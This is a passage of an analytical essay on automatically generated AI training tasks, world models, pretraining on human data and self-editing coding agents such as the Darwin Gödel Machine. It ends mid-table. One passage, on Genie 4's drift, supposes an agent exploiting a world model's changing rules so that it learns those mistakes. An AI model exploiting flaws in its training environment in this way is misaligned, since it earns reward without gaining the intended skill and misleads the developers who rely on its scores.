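| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | Running the program | Mathematics average from 23.9% to 39.1%; coding from 56.6% to 61.6% |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 base model, 8 billion parameters | The student's most common answer | Mathematics average from 49.2% to 54.7% after three rounds |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Meta's Code World Model, 32 billion parameters | The software's tests | 10.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs |

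The gain in mathematics is the most surprising result, since Absolute Zero's exercises were all about code. Its final model also did slightly better overall than earlier models of the same size trained on problems people had selected. In a control experiment, Zhao's team stopped training the teacher and simply asked the model for new tasks, and the average score fell only a little. Most of the benefit apparently came from having plenty of checkable exercises, and little from learning which ones to set.

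R-Zero trains a student model on its own majority answers, without an independent check. A student can improve for a while this way, but the answers it learns from become less accurate as the questions get harder. Over R-Zero's three rounds, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%.

All three methods start from models already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. "Zero data" in the title of Zhao's paper means that nobody supplied extra training problems. The model could already write Python before it generated its first exercise, and Self-play SWE-RL trained its model on programs that people had written for their own purposes. The starting model probably also explains why the exercises were useful. A random network asked for an instructive program would produce gibberish, and filtering its output for difficulty would not fix that.

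People also chose the subject. Zhao's team decided on Python and on the three kinds of question. A reward for difficulty keeps a learner working at the limit of its abilities, but it doesn't favor the skills most worth developing. A model could keep setting itself longer and longer chains of string manipulation indefinitely and still earn the full reward for its role as teacher.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

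Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune addressed this problem in 2023 with OMNI (open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness). Earlier methods picked tasks by learning progress, meaning how fast a learner's success rate is changing. This measure excludes tasks that are too hard or already mastered, but it still allows endless dull ones. In a survival game, for example, an agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood can make measurable progress by learning to collect two, then three.

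OMNI adds a second filter, a language model that receives a list of the tasks the agent can already do and picks which of the others would be interesting to learn next. The agent then practises mainly on tasks that pass both filters. The researchers tested this in three simulated worlds, including the survival game Crafter, where they padded the task list with repetitive variations and with tasks far beyond the agent's reach. Agents using OMNI learned more than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

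OMNI could still choose only among tasks that its environment allowed. OMNI-EPIC, by Maxence Faldor, Zhang, Antoine Cully and Clune, removes that limit by having language models write the environment. One model reads descriptions of related tasks that the agents have learned or failed, and proposes a new one in words, such as crossing a bridge of moving platforms. Another model turns the description into a program that contains the simulated world, the reward and a test for success. The new task is then compared with similar ones in the archive and rejected if it adds nothing interesting. If it is accepted, a simulated robot tries to learn it by reinforcement learning. If the robot fails, a model can rewrite the task to be easier.

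OMNI-EPIC describes its system as Darwin Complete in principle, because code can describe anything a computer can simulate, but its experiments used only one physics simulator. The full system produced a more varied set of tasks than versions without the archive or without the judgement of which tasks are interesting, and its robots learned more new tasks. The longest run, which shows the variety best, skipped the training and assumed that a robot could learn every task, so there is stronger evidence that the system can keep inventing tasks than that robots can keep learning them.

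These two systems come closer than any others to answering the question Clune left open in 2019. They use a language model's learned sense of what people find interesting. The model can classify a third piece of wood as boring because it was trained on a great deal of writing that reflects what people find boring. This is very practical, but the model's judgment can extend only about as far as that writing, and a path to general AI might run through tasks that people would have dismissed. Clune's radar example illustrates the same limit in human foresight, which is awkward for his own solution.

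### Playable worlds

World models offer a third kind of encoding. A world model predicts what a player would see next from what the player has seen and done. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that a person or an agent can walk around in. The scene runs at 24 frames a second and stays consistent for a few minutes. One purpose, according to NeurIPS's keynote abstract *Genie 3*, is to train agents in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". On 27 October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor with sound and better physics. Only selected testers could use it at first, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). On 18 November Google opened it to eligible subscribers of its AI Ultra plan (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

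DeepMind has tested whether an agent improves by practising in such worlds. Its agent, SIMA 2, plays three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team (2025, *SIMA 2*), which includes Clune, built it from Gemini, Google's language model, and trained it mostly on recordings of people playing. The recordings were essential, since two Gemini models without this training completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks in the games that SIMA 2 learned from.

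The team then had SIMA 2 continue learning without further human play. One copy of Gemini looked at the game and set tasks that seemed achievable, another scored video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on its own scored attempts. In ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never trained on, the team first fixed the list of tasks to see whether practice alone helped. The agent first succeeded on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it passed the success threshold on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game. When Gemini also chose the tasks, the agent learned to use the game's unfamiliar crafting menu and eventually built a shelter.

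In the Genie 3 experiment, SIMA 2 practised tasks in generated cities, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the team tested it in generated countryside. It improved on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the countryside tasks. The SIMA Team call Genie the realisation of Clune's universal world model and describe the experiment as the first preliminary working example of an agent learning inside one.

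The second description is fair, but the first is generous. Genie makes worlds that a camera can move through, and it isn't clear how it would produce a lesson in chess or algebra. The tasks in the experiment were mostly navigation, and there was no comparison group that spent the same time practising in ordinary video games, so the experiment can't show that generated worlds teach anything those games don't.

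Robotics provides a stronger test, because the exam takes place in the real world. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, started with a model that turns camera images and instructions into the movements of a robot arm, and improved it by reinforcement learning inside a video world model trained on recordings of real robots. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, watched each imagined attempt and judged whether it had succeeded. As a comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator. These are the success rates on a real robot:

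| Task | Starting model | After training in SIMPLER | After training in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The hand-built simulator included exact copies of these tasks, which were missing from the world model's training set, but it still did worse on three of the four. The test was small, with about 50 attempts per task, and SIMPLER needed a different reward because the starting model almost never completed a task there. Even so, an increase from 4% to 72% is hard to attribute to chance. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* uses a similar approach in Minecraft. Its system, Dreamer 4, learned a model of the game from recorded human play, practised inside that model, and then collected diamonds in the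 real game in a few of its attempts.

So agents have gained from training in generated worlds, at least in navigation, simple manipulation and one video game. There is less evidence for the newest generator, Genie 4. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects viewers' reports of a castle tower that changes from square to round and a motorcyclist who gains a helmet mid-ride, and notes that Google lists such drift as a limitation. The article also points out that the demonstrations don't show how well a robot trained in Genie 4 would do outside it. If a world's rules change when an agent looks away, the agent can exploit the changes, and would then be learning the world model's mistakes.

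### What people still decide

Leading developers have automated the making of training tasks more than either of Clune's other two pillars. They have largely dropped architecture search, and DeepMind's learning rule has not moved beyond games. By contrast, DeepSeek has used a model to build practice environments for a widely used model, because this was cheaper than hiring people to write them. The trend claim holds up better here than in any other part of training. Clune's hypothesis that making a generator would be easier than making the curriculum by hand looks right for reinforcement-learning exercises in fields where a program can check the answer.

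It looks premature in fields without such a check, where somebody has to say what a good answer is. A billion-dollar budget for environments suggests that developers still rely heavily on people to do this. SIMA 2's scoring is automatic, but its standard came from people, because the team adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts.

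People no longer have to choose each training task, but they still shape the judgement of what is worth learning. Gemini picked SIMA 2's tasks during play, and OMNI-EPIC proposes tasks nobody has thought of. Developers still write the instruction that tells the task-setting model what to aim for, and SIMA Team told theirs to concentrate on skills that help a player progress in the game. Beyond that instruction, the model learned what to treat as important from human text. A defender of Clune can reasonably reply that he allowed for this in 2019, when he proposed giving the environment generator access to the Internet. By that standard, OMNI-EPIC is a small-scale version of what he proposed.

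Evolution created its challenges without a model of what people find interesting, and nobody has come close to matching that with an algorithm. The nearest is POET, which chose its courses by difficulty and novelty alone, but it had to be confined to a world where every skill worth learning was a way of walking. When researchers gave their algorithms a wider choice of tasks, they used a language model to choose among them. No developer has reported a system that starts from a pretrained model, sets its own tasks for months across many subjects, and ends up ahead of a model whose developers bought the best environments available. Such a system would be convincing evidence that the third pillar had been fully automated.

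## Pretraining on human data as a shortcut

Nearly all programs that invent training tasks across many subjects start from a model that has already learned from human writing or video. Clune explained why in March 2023, when an interviewer asked whether ChatGPT and similar models were a rival to AI-GAs. He said he had added pretraining on human data as an optional fourth pillar, since an AI-GA could do without it but would probably take much longer. He concluded that "GPT alone will not be enough", but that GPT inside an AI-GA might reach the goal decades sooner.

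This also serves as a reply to the argument that language models undercut his thesis:

1. An algorithm that starts from scratch can produce general AI, but the computation may cost far too much.
2. Pretraining on human data covers much of the distance cheaply.
3. Human data alone doesn't take a system past what people already know.
4. Going further takes the three original pillars: learned architectures, learned learning algorithms and generated environments.
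5. So language models are a starting point for AI-GAs, and their success doesn't count against the thesis.

Nearly everyone would accept that human data saves effort. The claim that pretrained models will then need all three pillars is much less secure.

### Learning Minecraft from videos

Clune's main evidence for the shortcut is a project he worked on at OpenAI. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game where players gather materials to make better and better tools. The agent used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls at 20 actions a second. Its goal was to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions.

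Reinforcement learning can only reinforce something that has happened at least once. To collect a single log, a player who is already facing a tree has to attack it 60 times in a row. An agent that attacks half the time, at random, manages this with probability

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{60}\approx 9\times10^{-19}$$

The team's reinforcement-learning runs lasted about 14 billion frames. Even if a new attempt could begin at every frame, random play would produce a log this way in about one run in 80 million, and a log is only the first of many steps.

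People have posted a huge amount of Minecraft video online, but it doesn't show which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their actions. They used the recordings to train a labelling network, which infers the action at a given moment from the frames before and after it. This is fairly easy. If the character leaves the ground, for example, the player has probably just pressed the jump key. On recordings it hadn't seen, the network got 90.6% of key presses right. About 100 hours of recordings, costing some $2,000, would have been almost as good.

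The team then ran the labelling network over 70,000 hours of online video and trained a model with 500 million parameters to predict the player's next action from the frames so far. The objective is the same as a language model's, with actions in place of words.

The pretrained model played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables per hour against the contractors' 5.44. It proved useful as a starting point for reinforcement learning, for which the researchers used a smaller version with 248 million parameters. They rewarded the agent for each new item on the way to the pickaxe and gave it ten minutes per game.

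| Where reinforcement learning started | Reward | How far the agent got |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | A few sticks; never reliably a log |
| Pretrained model | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Pretrained model, then extra training on early-game videos | 25 | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |

Skilled players given the same ten minutes made the diamond pickaxe in 12% of games. The best agent reached the items just before it more often than they did, making an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games (57% for the players) and collecting diamonds in almost 20% (15% for the players).

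This is about as clear as evidence from a single experiment can be that human data takes an agent much of the way to competence. The videos made useful behaviour common enough for reinforcement learning to find and strengthen, though they didn't make the agent good at Minecraft on their own. In a separate test that varied the amount of pretraining data, the agent learned to make stone tools only with the full 70,000 hours.

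The experiment is weaker evidence about how hard it is to start from scratch. Part of the difficulty came from the controls, and earlier researchers had got agents to collect diamonds, though very rarely, by giving them simpler controls. The agent that started from random weights also had no special method for exploring. Clune had helped to invent one, Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. According to Clune's slides, its best score in Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard Atari game, was about 18 million points, while the human record was about 1.2 million. Baker and colleagues didn't compare pretraining with a method like this.

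Clune said in 2023 that without pretraining even a planet-sized computer probably wouldn't have learned to make the pickaxe. He was talking about ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas an AI-GA would also search for better learners and better tasks. His remark therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with his argument that evolution, which had a whole planet, proves that learning from scratch works. In his slides he allows that meta-learning from scratch could in theory solve such problems, but adds that it "might take forever". Nobody has measured how long it would take, so the claim that it would take far too long is a reasonable guess.

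### Starting from scratch at Go

The best-known evidence against the shortcut comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Its developers had first trained it to predict moves from a large collection of human games, then improved it through self-play. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and the rules of Go and trained without any human games. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

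For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives a probability $p_a$ for every possible move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of who will win. A search program uses these numbers to explore possible continuations and arrives at better probabilities, $\pi_a$. When the game ends, the result $z$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training lowers

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

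The network learns to guess immediately what the search took many steps to find. The next search starts from these better guesses and finds even better moves.

Learning from scratch worked in Go because a player facing a copy of itself wins about half its games, however badly it plays, so it can learn from every game. An agent in Minecraft has no such opponent and has to wait for a first success, which almost never comes. Go also has exact rules that a computer can simulate quickly, and every game has a clear winner.

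The relevant comparison for Clune's reply is between a system that learns from people and then practises and one that only practises. A copy of AlphaGo Zero's network, trained only to predict human moves, predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. That shows only that practice works better than imitation without practice, which Clune would accept. A version called AlphaGo Master is a closer test, since it started from human games and then learned by nearly the same self-play method. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, beat it by 89 games to 11. Master also used some hand-made features, so the human games may not have been what held it back, but they gave it no lasting advantage.

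So learning from scratch can be feasible, at least in Go, and a head start from human data can be temporary. How far that lesson extends depends on how much of the world resembles Go. Medicine and business, for example, have no exact rules under which a system could learn by playing against itself. Programming and formal mathematics lie in between. A computer can check the answer, as in Go, but a beginner choosing symbols at random would almost never produce a correct one, much as random actions rarely succeed in Minecraft. Pretraining followed by reinforcement learning should work especially well in such fields, and they are where language models have advanced most.

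### Where the new theorems came from

The mathematical results of 2026 are the best available test of whether human data can take a system past what people know. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that solutions to the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. An internal system produced the proof in September, after the question had been open for roughly 90 years.

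These systems clearly went beyond what people knew, but we don't yet know how much of that came from the knowledge they absorbed in pretraining, from whatever they gained in later reinforcement learning, or from the search they did on each problem.

Pretraining's contribution is visible in the solutions themselves. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses to a batch of results that OpenAI released on 6 October. One of these mathematicians, Roman Sauer, has a favourite trick of replacing a manifold (a kind of curved space) with an object from ergodic theory, another branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. The model presumably learned the trick from the literature, and its new contribution was to see that the trick would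 work on these problems. Sauer was stunned by the solutions and called them deeply creative.

The amount of search varied enormously. The Navier–Stokes effort used 10,000 AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). It took 88 hours, which would be about a century of work for a single agent if all of them worked throughout. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average October result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of those results came from one prompt to one agent.

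OpenAI did try many problems, which is also a kind of search. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, solving 63% of those in full and special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which are the easiest results to find by trying many possibilities, and most of the rest are general proofs.

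A little arithmetic shows what search can and can't do. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a computer can check the answer, then $n$ independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in ten thousand, ten thousand attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If $p$ is one in a trillion, that chance falls to about one in a hundred million. Search therefore does little when $p$ is negligible, much as 14 billion frames of Minecraft did nothing for an agent that started from random weights. Training had to make a proof at least somewhat likely before 10,000 agents could find it.

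It is harder to say how much of that was due to pretraining and how much to reinforcement learning. OpenAI didn't describe how it trained the model in its announcement. djbinder recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models because they couldn't multiply reliably. In mid-2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the results on open problems followed in 2026. Over those years developers added a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which suggests that it contributed. But they also built larger models and improved their data, so the timeline can't separate the causes. A clean test would give a base model, fresh from pretraining, the same problems and the same number of attempts.

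The Navier–Stokes case also involves a dispute about training data. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had spent almost a year on related problems with help from Claude and from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him that the model hadn't looked up user data, but he says it didn't answer the question about training. If the drafts were in the training data, the system relied partly on human work to reach its result. The dispute doesn't affect the hundreds of results in other areas.

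Pretraining probably supplied most of the techniques, and reinforcement learning the ability to combine them coherently over hours of reasoning. Large-scale search mattered for at least one of the hardest problems. If that is right, human data alone still isn't enough, but this helps Clune less than it seems to, because no leading developer relies on human data alone. Mathematics is also the easiest field for a system that has to go beyond what people know. Clune's example in 2023 was a cure for cancer, which takes laboratories, patients and years to test.

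### Whether going further takes all three pillars

Clune gave a reason for each pillar. Choosing experiments that might lead to a cancer cure is close to the third, generating learning environments, and learning more from their results calls for the second, meta-learning the learning algorithms. He conceded that nobody can train a GPT-sized model for every candidate architecture, but he imagined an automated system that finds good principles in small experiments, as human researchers do, and tries only a few designs at full scale.

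AI systems have gone beyond human knowledge in mathematics with much less than the three pillars. As far as the published recipes show, people design these systems' architecture and reinforcement learning rule, and people posed the open problems. Automatically generated exercises may well have helped, so the third pillar has a plausible role, but the other two do not. If "going further" means solving problems that nobody has solved, the premise that it takes all three pillars looks false for mathematics.

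A defender can answer that "further" should mean further without end, and in any field. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make the best case for this. They begin with a definition. Imagine an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another and tries to predict what comes next. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting product number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every $T>t$, there is a later $T'>T$ with

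$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that something harder to predict is always still to come. It is learnable if seeing more always helps, meaning that for $t<t'<T$

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable to an observer. A television showing random static is learnable, but it shows nothing new once the observer knows what static is like. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it is novel but not learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

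Hughes and colleagues argue that a foundation model (a large pretrained model, such as a language model) is not open-ended by this definition. It learned from a fixed body of data, so an observer who has modelled that data will eventually stop being surprised. AlphaGo meets the definition because its play kept surprising experts, who could still learn from it, but it could only play Go. Hughes and colleagues want to combine an open-ended algorithm that generates and tests ideas with a foundation model that steers it towards ideas people care about.

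They admitted two complications in 2024. Developers periodically retrain their models on new data, so the data isn't fixed. And a model might use its context to recombine ideas endlessly if something outside the model could check whether they were valid. This has now largely happened in mathematics, where the external check is a proof checker such as Lean, which OpenAI used for the Navier–Stokes proof and many of the October results. The verdict on a model by itself still holds, more or less by definition, but we can no longer infer much from it about what a model can do as part of a larger system.

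That doesn't make the larger system open-ended. The 372 results answer a list of questions that people wrote, and the definition requires novelty that continues after the list is finished. Hughes and colleagues describe a DeepMind agent, AdA, that practised in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. It kept acquiring abilities that would surprise an observer, but the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. The run of results in mathematics could level off too.

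The system may also not meet the other half of the definition, which requires that the observers, in this case people, can learn from what they see. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in the October papers if they come to understand them. But 372 papers arrived on one day, and OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten. Under this definition, a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from its output, however good its theorems are.

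Even if Hughes and colleagues are right that superhuman AI must be open-ended, they don't show that it requires all three pillars. They propose reinforcement learning, self-improvement, task generation and evolutionary algorithms, most of which belong with the third pillar. They see no need for a learned architecture, and although they want agents that improve themselves, they don't ask for a learned replacement for gradient descent. A more defensible premise would be that further progress requires practice on tasks beyond the human record, with a reliable way to check the results. That is true and important, but by 2026 every leading developer also believes it, so it is no reason to expect the next advance to come from AI-GAs in particular.

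### Learning from experience instead

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that human data is running out as a source of progress in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. They think agents should instead learn mainly from their own experience, over long stretches of interaction, with rewards based on the effects of their actions in the world rather than on a person's opinion of their plans.

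"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, as one of its main examples. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated some 100 million more by working with a proof checker, so human proofs were about a thousandth of the total. But the system also began as a pretrained language model, so it learned from human data first, as Clune recommends. The example is an excellent argument for spending more on reinforcement learning, but it doesn't work as an argument against a human head start.

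Sutton went further than the essay in the 2025 interview. Patel suggested that a language model could be a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice, people who start from human knowledge get locked into that approach, and methods that scale better overtake them. This is a claim about researchers' habits, and he said he was speculating about the cause.

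Starting with human text doesn't seem to have locked developers into relying on it, since they have moved quickly into reinforcement learning. There may be a technical kind of lock-in, though. Baker and colleagues had to penalise their Minecraft agent for drifting away from the pretrained model. Without the penalty, it forgot skills it had learned from the videos before it could use them, and it never got past the early items. Developers of language models often use a similar penalty, which preserves what the model learned from people by keeping it close to how people behave. They can relax the penalty over time, but nobody knows whether a model trained this way ends up where it would have without starting from human data.

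Silver and Sutton now have companies, Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab, whose results may eventually settle the matter. If either built a system that learned from scratch and overtook pretrained models in some broad field, that would seriously weaken the shortcut reply. It would also support Clune's original thesis, which proposed learning in simulated worlds without pretraining on human data. Clune would have some support whichever approach won, but he couldn't claim to have predicted both outcomes.

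### Tangled representations

Clune also co-authored a paper that casts doubt on his own shortcut. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that conventional training leaves a network badly organised inside, even when its answers are good. They call this pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores what should be one piece of knowledge as several disconnected pieces, and entangled because behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other.

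Their main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked, with no target in mind. The researchers then used gradient descent to train similar networks to draw the same pictures. The outputs matched, but the networks represented the pictures differently inside. Changing one weight in a Picbreeder network that draws a skull might open and close the mouth, while changing one weight in the conventionally trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense.

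If large models have the same problem, ordinary tests won't reveal it. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains why by distinguishing between observing a system and intervening in it. Two networks can give identical answers to every question drawn from the usual data, and so get the same score on any benchmark made of those questions, but respond differently when something in the underlying process changes. This matters for the shortcut reply because a fourth pillar is supposed to support years of further learning, and a network full of duplicated and tangled knowledge might be hard to build on. It might have to learn the same correction in several places, and break something else each time.

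There are reasons to doubt that the problem is so serious. Training a network to draw one skull does not reward it for capturing what skulls have in common, whereas a language model's training data contains the same ideas in millions of contexts. A model that can apply Sauer's trick to two distant problems has evidently stored it in a reusable form, at least in that case. The older evidence is also mixed. Clune's 2019 paper reports that networks evolved towards human-chosen goals that changed were smaller and more modular, so that one change might enlarge both eyes of a face. But it also reports that networks bred for novelty, which Lehman and Stanley had found to be more compact, were no faster at adapting to new tasks.

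The suspicion also applies to gradient descent towards a fixed objective, whatever the data. If it is right, AlphaGo Zero would have the same problem, although it never saw a human game. It would therefore be an argument for changing how pretraining works, perhaps by learning in a more open-ended order, rather than for leaving out human data. That change would give Clune's second and third pillars a role from the very start of training. A useful experiment would compare how well models with tidier and messier internal structure keep learning new subjects without forgetting old ones.

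### Whether the fourth pillar was an afterthought

Critics can fairly complain that Clune added human data to his thesis only after training on human data had proved successful. His slogan that AI sees further by "standing on the shoulders of giant human datasets" dates from 2022, two years after GPT-3.

However, Clune suggested using human data before the slogan appeared, so he did not invent the idea once he needed it. In the 2019 passage about giving the environment generator access to the Internet, he mentioned imitating skills from online videos, such as those on YouTube, and called such data a "treasure trove" for AI-GAs. The Minecraft project followed that suggestion almost literally three years later.

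The thesis did come to depend more on human data. In 2019 human data took up one paragraph, as an interesting way to help with the third pillar. The Minecraft project had no environment generator, and people chose the game, the search terms for the videos and the reward for each item. By 2023 the whole plan relied on human data to be practical. A thesis that expected general AI to emerge from virtual worlds, with Internet data as an optional extra, is bolder than one that expects to start from most of what people have ever written online. Clune's amendment is legitimate, but it makes the thesis less bold, so he can claim less credit than he could have if the original version had come true.

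The amended thesis predicts that GPT alone won't be enough, but the prediction depends on what "alone" means. If it means pretraining only, the prediction is probably right and hardly anyone disputes it. If it also includes the reinforcement learning that people now routinely add, language models have already gone further than the prediction suggests, at least in mathematics. Clune didn't specify which he meant, and in early 2023 he had less reason to.

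### Human text as the product of evolution

In his slides, Clune gives two examples of processes that innovate endlessly, natural evolution and human culture, including science, technology and art. Human text is a record of that culture, written by brains that evolution produced. A more ambitious argument for connecting language models with the thesis is therefore that pretraining still depends on the computationally intensive outer loop, but the loop has already run, over 3.5 billion years of evolution and several thousand years of writing. A language model starts from its results.

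This convincingly explains why the shortcut saves so much work. Textbooks already arrange problems in order of difficulty, and the literature records which ideas turned out to be useful for which others. An algorithm starting from scratch would have to discover all of that itself. Clune acknowledged in 2023 that the shortcut also has a drawback, since a system that never saw human data might develop a much less human kind of intelligence, which he thought could be valuable for studying the range of possible minds.

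But human data records the products of an open-ended process much more fully than the process itself. Hughes and colleagues point out that people seldom write down in full how ideas develop and inventions come about. A published proof usually leaves out the months of failed attempts, so a model trained to predict published proofs has few of those attempts to learn from. Reinforcement learning may help in mathematics largely because it lets a model make its own failed attempts and learn from them.

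If descent from an open-ended process were enough to make language models a success for AI-GAs, every hand-designed system would count as one too. Deep Blue's chess features came from human experts, whose brains came from evolution and whose knowledge of openings came from centuries of chess culture. The Transformer would also count, since its designers are products of evolution. That would leave no manual path for Clune to argue against.

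## Language models that search for better AI systems

Researchers can already test one prediction of the shortcut reply. If human data gets us much of the way to general AI, an automated search that starts from a pretrained model should find improvements that older searches such as Primer's missed or lacked the compute to find. Since 2022 several teams, often including Clune, have used language models to propose the changes that a search tries.

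The systems they built differ in what the search may change, what people fixed beforehand, who chose the goal, and how large the gain was. A gain is also hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. For instance, RLDiscover's largest gain mostly vanished when the search started from better versions of the same algorithm.

### Models that propose the changes

Evolutionary search over programs has long spent most of its time on programs that don't work, because a random change to a program usually breaks it. In 2022 Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues at OpenAI introduced Evolution through Large Models, a method that uses a language model trained on code to propose changes a programmer might make. Starting from a few short Python programs that described simulated walking robots, their system produced hundreds of thousands of working variants, although the model hadn't seen this kind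 of robot in pretraining. People wrote the simulator and decided what counted as a good robot.

That search produced robots, so there was no gain in AI to measure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a study of automatically designed optimizers, lists the search with OMNI-EPIC among early systems that are limited because the agent never rewrites the machinery that produces its improvements.

Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Clune applied the idea to AI itself in Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS, 2024). ADAS searches over an agent's code, including its prompts, its tools and the order of its steps. A model called the meta-agent writes a new agent, a benchmark scores it, and the meta-agent uses the result when it writes the next. People choose the benchmark and write the meta-agent, which stays the same throughout. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later tested the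 same approach on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The score rose from 20% to 39%, but the starting agent was deliberately very simple.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, can work on any program whose results a computer can score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to alter some of the better ones, and scores the new versions with an evaluator that the user typically supplies.

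Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve the software that trains its language model, Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. Since Google's engineers had already worked hard on this code, the 1% is more convincing than a large gain over a weak baseline. But the search only made the same training faster, without changing what the model learned or how it learned.

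AlphaEvolve's users also did much of the work. They write the problem statement and a first, usually naive, program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system, reports that experts spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and revising the objective before AlphaEvolve began moving towards valid solutions. Specifying the objective precisely can be most of the research, even if the search that follows takes little effort.

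### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Clune's group built with the company Sakana AI, removes the fixed meta-agent. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so the DGM tests each change on a benchmark instead.

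The search starts with one coding agent, built around a language model whose weights never change. The agent can run commands and edit files. Its own program is also a set of files, so it can edit itself:

1. The DGM picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. The parent's model reads records of how the parent did on benchmark tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
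4. The DGM tries the new agent on ten tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive and faces more tasks. Otherwise the DGM discards it.

The archive distinguishes the DGM from ordinary trial and error. If agent $i$ has a benchmark score of $s_i$ and already has $n_i$ working children, its chance of becoming the next parent is roughly

$$p_i\propto\frac{s_i}{1+n_i}$$

An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.1, while one that scores 30% and has none gets 0.3, so the weaker agent is three times as likely to be picked. Every agent keeps some chance of being picked, because a change that lowers the score at first can still lead to better agents later. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

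Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench and 80 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
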